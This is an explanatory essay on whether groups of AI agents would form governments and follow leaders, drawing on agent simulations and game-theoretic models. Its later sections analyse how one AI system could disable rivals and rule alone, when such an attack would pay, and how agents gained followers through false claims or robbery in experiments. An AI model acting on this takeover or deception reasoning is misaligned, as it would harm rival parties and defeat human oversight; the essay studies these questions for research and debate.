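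Agents were far more willing to support an expulsion if it would happen later. Rehm tested one law, varying only when it would expel someone. Agents voted for it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion was due later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most had understood the law, since two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote. A group of AI systems might therefore find it easier to agree on harsh rules before anyone knows whom they will hurt. Such a rule would be harder to keep once its victim was known, if the victim and its friends could repeal it.

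The wording of the prompt could matter even more. In the smallest lake, 91% of agents accepted their own expulsion after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after reading one about self-interest. Owners who control their agents' prompts could therefore do a lot to strengthen or weaken a government of AI systems.

Rehm found that giving agents more time to reason in the smallest lake raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%, though every successful group ended with fewer than its original five members. A treasury of 100 units also raised success to 27.5%, and ten of those eleven successful groups kept all five members. A well-managed lake would leave the agents at most 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Most groups still failed, because they had to pass laws both to share out the treasury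 and to manage the lake at the same time. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised success only to 15%, and that agent enacted fewer laws than a voting group did.

### Who would make the rules hold

The software in Rehm's game carried out the laws, so no agent could disobey them. The game tests whether agents can agree on rules, but not whether they would obey them or devote resources to enforcing them. A real AI government would need to control something its members depended on, such as the software that allocates their computing time. As long as a company ran that software, the company could overrule any law the agents passed.

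Without enforcement, whether a common rule held would probably depend on which models had to follow it. Affonso found that Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round of a game, when nobody could punish them. Google's newest models cooperated throughout repeated games but always defected when punishment was impossible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents sometimes respected one another's vetoes without a formal penalty for ignoring them, but nearly all of these agents were instances of one model. A government of several models might need rules that work even for its least cooperative members.

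Small simulations are useful because researchers can repeat a situation hundreds of times and change one detail, as Rehm did with the date of an expulsion. They are much less useful for predicting what a large population would do. Five agents sharing a lake are too few to form the rival parties, black markets or breakaway groups that a real government might face. Lee and colleagues argue that a true society of AI agents doesn't exist yet. They think it would need many agents that interact over a long time under shared rules, each with its own objectives and enough autonomy to act on them.

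The autonomy requirement also applies to unions. Lee and colleagues say that trading programs that only carry out their firms' strategies are at most a society of firms. Similarly, if rival owners told their agents to stop working for a customer, it would be misleading to call the agents a union, because they would be taking part in the owners' boycott. A better test would give agents real work and let them refuse it, even though refusing would set back their own goals. The company could then replace them, cut off their messages or offer a few of them better terms, and researchers could count how many still refused.

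## Whether a leader would emerge, and whether it would be the most capable machine

Agents that struggle to agree on laws could follow one of their members instead, though having a single lawmaker helped only a little in Rehm's smallest lake.

A leader is an agent whose directions many others follow, whether somebody appointed it, the others elected it or they defer to it. The prediction that AI systems would have a leader combines three claims: that groups do better with one, that the members would accept one, and that it would be the most capable of them. Each can be true without the others. For example, a group of identical copies may need a leader but has no most capable member. A very capable system might also rule over rivals that never agreed to follow it.

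### What a leader adds

A leader is most useful when a group has several workable plans and has to settle on one. Suppose ten agents must all use the same one of five equally good message formats. If each picks at random, the chance that all ten match is about one in two million. If any one of them announces its choice and the rest copy it, they always match.

A leader's ability starts to matter when some plans are better than others. Suppose agents A and B choose between a plan worth 10 to each of them and one worth 6, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A identifies the better plan 90% of the time and B 60% of the time, independently of each other. If each follows its own judgement, each averages 5.64, because they often disagree. If both follow B, they average 8.4, and if both follow A, they average 9.6. Having the more capable agent lead is better, but most of the gain comes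 from having a leader at all.

A majority vote can be right more often than the group's most capable member. In List's example, eleven voters make independent errors and are each right 60% of the time, and their majority would do better than a leader that was right 70% of the time. Copies that all make the same errors would gain little from voting, but no copy would make a better leader than another.

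In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader needs some power to reward or punish, because announcing a plan isn't enough to get the others to cooperate. A leader may also choose the plan that suits it best. If one plan gives A 3 and B 2, the other gives A 2 and B 3, and both get nothing when they choose different plans, B would rather follow A than have no leader. But B would prefer to lead, so the two may quarrel over who leads or take turns.

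### Choosing a leader by rule

Networks often need one machine to coordinate the rest, so computer scientists have worked for decades on how to choose it. Hector Garcia-Molina published a well-known solution, the bully algorithm, in 1982. Every machine has a unique number and knows the others' numbers, and the highest-numbered working machine takes charge.

1. A machine that gets no reply from the leader sends an election message to every machine with a higher number.
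2. If none of them answers within a set time, it becomes the leader and informs all the machines with lower numbers.
3. If one does answer, the sender drops out, and the machine that answered goes through the same steps.
4. A machine that restarts after a failure also calls an election, so the highest-numbered machine takes over again as soon as it returns. This is where the algorithm gets its name.

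Suppose there are five machines, numbered 1 to 5, and machine 2 notices that machine 5 has failed. Machine 2 messages 3, 4 and 5, and gets answers from 3 and 4. Machine 3 then messages 4 and 5, and 4 answers. Machine 4 messages 5, gets no answer, and tells 1, 2 and 3 that it is now in charge. The election takes 12 messages.

If engineers numbered the machines by speed, the fastest working machine would always lead. This is probably the closest ordinary computing comes to AI systems following the most capable one. But the algorithm works because the machines have no interest in who leads and don't choose their own numbers. An AI agent that sought the job could claim a higher number than it deserved. Rival owners would also have to agree on a test of ability, and each would have a reason to train its agents for that test.

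*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents can agree on a leader without being given a rule for choosing one. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents were placed in a network where each could message only its neighbours. After several rounds of messages, every agent had to state whether it was the leader. The group succeeded if exactly one said yes, regardless of that agent's ability.

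A simple method would have worked every time. In each round, each agent could pass on the alphabetically first name it had heard so far. The agents had enough rounds for the alphabetically first name in the group to reach everyone, and the agent with that name would then be the leader.

| Model | Groups that agreed on one leader |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
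| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

Some of these scores are no better than chance. If every agent in a group of 16 answered yes with a probability of 1 in 16, exactly one would do so about 38% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse. When Grötschla and colleagues tried larger networks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell steadily, to nearly zero at 100 agents. Random answers with a probability of 1 in 100 would still have worked about 37% of the time.

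These are old models, and newer ones would probably do better. Coordinating is also harder when agents can reach only their neighbours than when they share a message board. OpenAI's agents had a shared board in July 2026, and several coordinators emerged there, but no single one that all the agents followed.

The transcripts suggest why the older groups failed. Agents often settled on a method too late, or followed one without telling their neighbours. They also tended to believe what others told them. In a related task, four agents running on OpenAI's o4-mini had to choose a set of coordinators. One wrongly claimed that all the connections ran through it, so it should be the only coordinator. Two of the other three believed it, and the group failed. An agent can evidently gain followers by making a confident claim, even if the claim is wrong.

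In another task, an agent called Henry sent its neighbours the message "PRIORITY: 42" and asked for their numbers. They treated the numbers as a way to decide who should choose first, and most picked different ones, though two picked 17. The agents had come up with something like the numbers in the bully algorithm, but theirs did not measure ability.

### Leaders chosen by vote

Agents may do better if they can compare what the candidates propose. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had groups of LLM agents share a stock of 100 units for up to six rounds. Whatever they left grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to 100 units. With average growth, eight agents could take 6.25 units each and the stock would still refill by the next round. The game ended if the stock fell below about 5 units.

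In the groups with elections, four agents ran for leader, each prompted to hold different values. The altruistic candidate was to put the group's reward above its own, the prosocial one to value both, the individualistic one to value mainly its own, and the competitive one to also favor poor results for the others. Each candidate wrote a policy, the remaining agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes led that round. All the agents then decided privately how much to take, so they didn't have to follow the leader's policy. The leader saw how much each had taken and reported it to the group.

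Across the three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than leaderless ones and survived 128.6% longer. The table gives the results for groups of eight agents running on GPT-4o, with prompts that encouraged honesty.

| Leader | Total harvest | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected each round | 179 | 4.5 |
| Always competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Always individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
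| Always altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Always prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |

Part of the gain from elections may come from the candidates themselves. They made up half of each elected group, and some took very little from the stock, whereas leaderless groups had only ordinary agents. The groups with a permanent leader are better evidence of a leader's effect, because they differed from leaderless groups in only one member. In groups of 20 agents on GPT-4.1, leaderless groups always used up the stock in the first round, while every group with a permanent prosocial leader lasted all six rounds. One agent's restraint couldn't have preserved the stock unless the other 19 also behaved differently. But the leader's reports may have helped as much as its directions, since they showed the agents what everybody had taken.

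Elected leaders also did better than permanent ones on average, with a harvest 16.7% higher, but the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, whose groups nearly always collapsed at once. Permanent prosocial leaders beat the elected average in GPT-4o groups, with both honest and deceptive prompts, and in the large GPT-4.1 groups. A group that already knew which member was prosocial would therefore have done better to appoint it than to hold elections. Elections were useful mainly for avoiding a bad leader when the group didn't know which members were prosocial.

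Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most often, and competitive ones frequently got no votes. Individualistic candidates did better in some of the groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, particularly when the prompts allowed lying. Agents still discussed candidates who lost. In groups with one candidate of each kind, the other agents mentioned the competitive candidates nearly as often as the prosocial ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

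Kind leaders may not be the most effective. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which a Mars colony survived longer when less altruistic agents led it, perhaps because they pushed others to contribute. A group may need a generous leader when members are likely to take too much for themselves, and a demanding one when nobody is likely to contribute.

The candidates in these elections differed in their values but not in their capability, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents would choose the most capable system. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly, using a team of different robots that each run on an LLM. The robots describe what they can do, bid for leadership, then vote for a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. The method completed more tasks than competing methods, and in fewer steps. But the robots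 also review their progress and correct mistakes, so the leader may account for only part of the advantage. The best planner on such a team also isn't necessarily the robot with the most useful body.

Even agents that can judge ability may vote on other grounds, such as loyalty to a model family.

### A system that no rival can challenge

A leader might also emerge without a vote, by becoming too strong to oppose. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers this case but is broader. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a single superintelligence or a group of AI systems bound by one agreement, so one could exist without the most capable machine in charge.

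Bostrom describes how the front-runner might get there alone. Suppose a system needs a year to go from human-level ability to strong superintelligence. For the first nine months, its developers do most of the work of improving it. Then, in a faster stage lasting three months, it mostly improves itself. If its closest rival is six months behind, the front-runner will finish three months before the rival reaches the faster stage. With these figures, the front-runner needs a lead of more than three months to finish before the rival reaches that stage.

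The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine the same contest in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. They ask whether one AI system would permanently disable its rivals (a unipolar outcome) or whether several would survive (a multipolar one). In the simplest version of their model, the first system prepares an attack while the second, which starts later, prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

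attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second system lags by 15 days, its defence is ready on day 18 and the attack fails. If it lags by 60 days, its defence isn't ready until day 63 and the attack succeeds. The model also allows for uncertainty about these times. If they vary modestly around averages of 30, 3 and 15 days, the chance that one system wins is about 0.3%. With an average attack time of 6 days and a lag of 60, the chance is almost 100%.

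Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, while the defender has to find and repair nearly all of them. They add that this advantage may shrink or reverse if both sides invest heavily, because a defender with enough resources can eventually find most weaknesses.

A system that could defeat its rival wouldn't necessarily attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 20%. If the rival could reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, for example by ending trade in response, the chance would have to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest that making failure worse for the attacker could help several systems survive.

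More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to defeat all of them to rule alone. If it has an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival, it exceeds the 60% it needs when it faces one, but its chance of defeating five is 33%. A system also might not know that it is the first. If it prepares an attack while a hidden rival is ahead, it may be destroyed before it has any defence.

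The model leaves out much that could change the result. It assumes that a finished defence is perfect, that a successful attack is final, and that each system acts alone. It also assumes that the systems fight instead of bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this last assumption by pointing to commitment problems, because a front-runner could accept a concession and attack anyway. They accept that the front-runner might keep a bargain if it had much to gain from trade, which would again favour several survivors.

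### Submission to a stronger neighbour

One system could also come to rule because others give in to it one at a time. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, produced this outcome with nine agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent owned land and needed food every day. It could farm, trade, give food away or rob another agent. A robbed agent could fight back or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its superior and was supposed to protect it.

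In all four runs with the standard settings, everyone ended up under a single ruler. One run reached this point on day 21. Across 85 runs, including many with other settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions to 4% once there was a ruler, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

The rules made this ending very likely. Submission was permanent, and an agent that conceded brought all its subordinates with it. Each submission therefore reduced the number of independent agents by one, and nothing could raise it again. With nine independent agents at the start, eight submissions left only one without a superior. Some of the peace also came from the rules, because subordinates couldn't refuse a superior's demands. If followers could have left or changed sides, the same agents might never have settled under one ruler.

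The ruler wasn't necessarily the strongest agent either. Strength only slightly affected who won a fight. An agent one standard deviation stronger than its opponent won about 55% of the time, and one three standard deviations stronger won about 65%. Agents were instructed to concede only if they were sure they would rarely win, which these odds seldom justified. They may have mistaken a run of bad luck for weakness and given in. Agents with longer memories did tend to come under one ruler sooner.

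### Alliances against the strongest

Weaker systems can combine against a stronger one. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and any system or group with more than half the total strength can impose its will. No system can do this alone, but any two can. The weakest system is therefore as useful to an ally as the strongest, and all three have equal power. If the strengths are instead 55, 25 and 20, the first system decides everything and the other two have no power, even together.

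Power shifts suddenly between these cases. A system with a strength of 49 against rivals with 26 and 25 has no more power than either of them. At 51, it has all the power. Its rivals therefore have good reason to act before it reaches that point, much as a side that expects to be overtaken may fight early.

A system of a given strength can have much more power when its rivals are small and numerous. The Shapley–Shubik index measures power by imagining that the systems join an alliance one by one in random order, and counting how often each one takes the alliance past half of the total strength. If three systems have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, each has a third of the power. If the system with 40 instead faces six rivals with 10 each, it takes the alliance past half whenever it joins third, fourth, fifth or sixth out of seven, so it has four sevenths of the power, or about 57%. The six rivals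 would also have trouble organising, which the index doesn't count.

The weaker systems could also ally with each other because each fears a stronger partner. Suppose two of the original three systems form an alliance, win, and later fight over what they have gained, with each side's chance of winning proportional to its strength. The middle system would have a 47% chance against the strongest but 58% against the weakest. The weakest would have a 38% chance against the strongest and 42% against the middle one. Both would therefore prefer each other to the strongest system as a partner, which could leave the most capable machine without an ally.

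Such an alliance may not last. If the two weaker systems agree to split a prize of 100 equally, the strongest can offer the weakest 60 and keep 40 for itself. The middle system can then win back either of them with a better offer. Whatever the division, some pair could do better by making a different deal, so the alliance needs a commitment that its members can't easily break. The weaker systems might also decide that the strongest is going to win and hurry to join it, hoping that early supporters will get better terms.

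Strengths also may not add up this neatly. The two weaker systems' strengths sum to 60, so they could lose up to a third of that to poor coordination and still match the strongest. But if the strongest system could find a weakness in the weaker systems' software that they couldn't find even by working together, the sum would be misleading.

A very capable leader can be worrying even when nobody is planning a war. In the earlier example with two plans, following the more capable agent was worth 9.6 and following the less capable one 8.4. Suppose the more capable agent might take everything once it led, leaving its followers with nothing, and the less capable one never would. The followers should then prefer the less capable leader if they think the chance of this is above 12.5%. An alliance might likewise choose the member that threatens the others least as its leader.

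This worry mostly disappears among copies with the same goal, because their leader would share that goal. The worry is also weaker if followers can remove a leader before it becomes too powerful. The agents in Faulkner and colleagues' experiment could remove theirs every round, and the leader controlled nothing they needed to survive.

### How long the most capable system stays ahead

Recently, no model has stayed the most capable for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. A model typically led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, but the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

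In Bostrom's example, the front-runner's lead had to exceed three months, so a rival seven weeks behind could still compete. Other competitors are further back. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) have been an average of about four months behind the best closed ones. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A front-runner might therefore face one or two close rivals instead of the whole field.

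Short gaps are less reassuring in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model if attacks are quick to prepare. With a lag of seven weeks, an attack that took 30 days to prepare would be ready before the second system had begun its defence. If the attack took 90 days and the defence took 3, the defender would be ready well in time. The index can't show which case is more realistic, because it measures performance on tests, not the ability to disable a rival. Developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, and one developer can hold the lead with several models in a row.

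The rapid turnover also matters for voluntary leadership. If AI systems had always followed the top model on the index, they would have changed leaders 17 times in a little over two years. Each change takes time, because the new leader has to learn the plans and the others have to learn how it works. Suppose a new leader loses its first week this way and then leads for six more before the next one arrives. It would have to achieve about 17% more per week than the old leader to make up for the lost week. A group that took this lost time into account would often keep a leader that was no longer the most capable.

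A group of AI systems might avoid most of the disruption of changing leaders by separating the position from the model. A developer could replace the model behind a leader but keep its notes, its name and its access to shared tools. If the group used digital signatures, as OpenAI's agents began to do in July 2026, the members would identify the leader by its key and might not notice that a different model was using it. Whoever controlled the key, including the company running the computers, could then decide which machine led.
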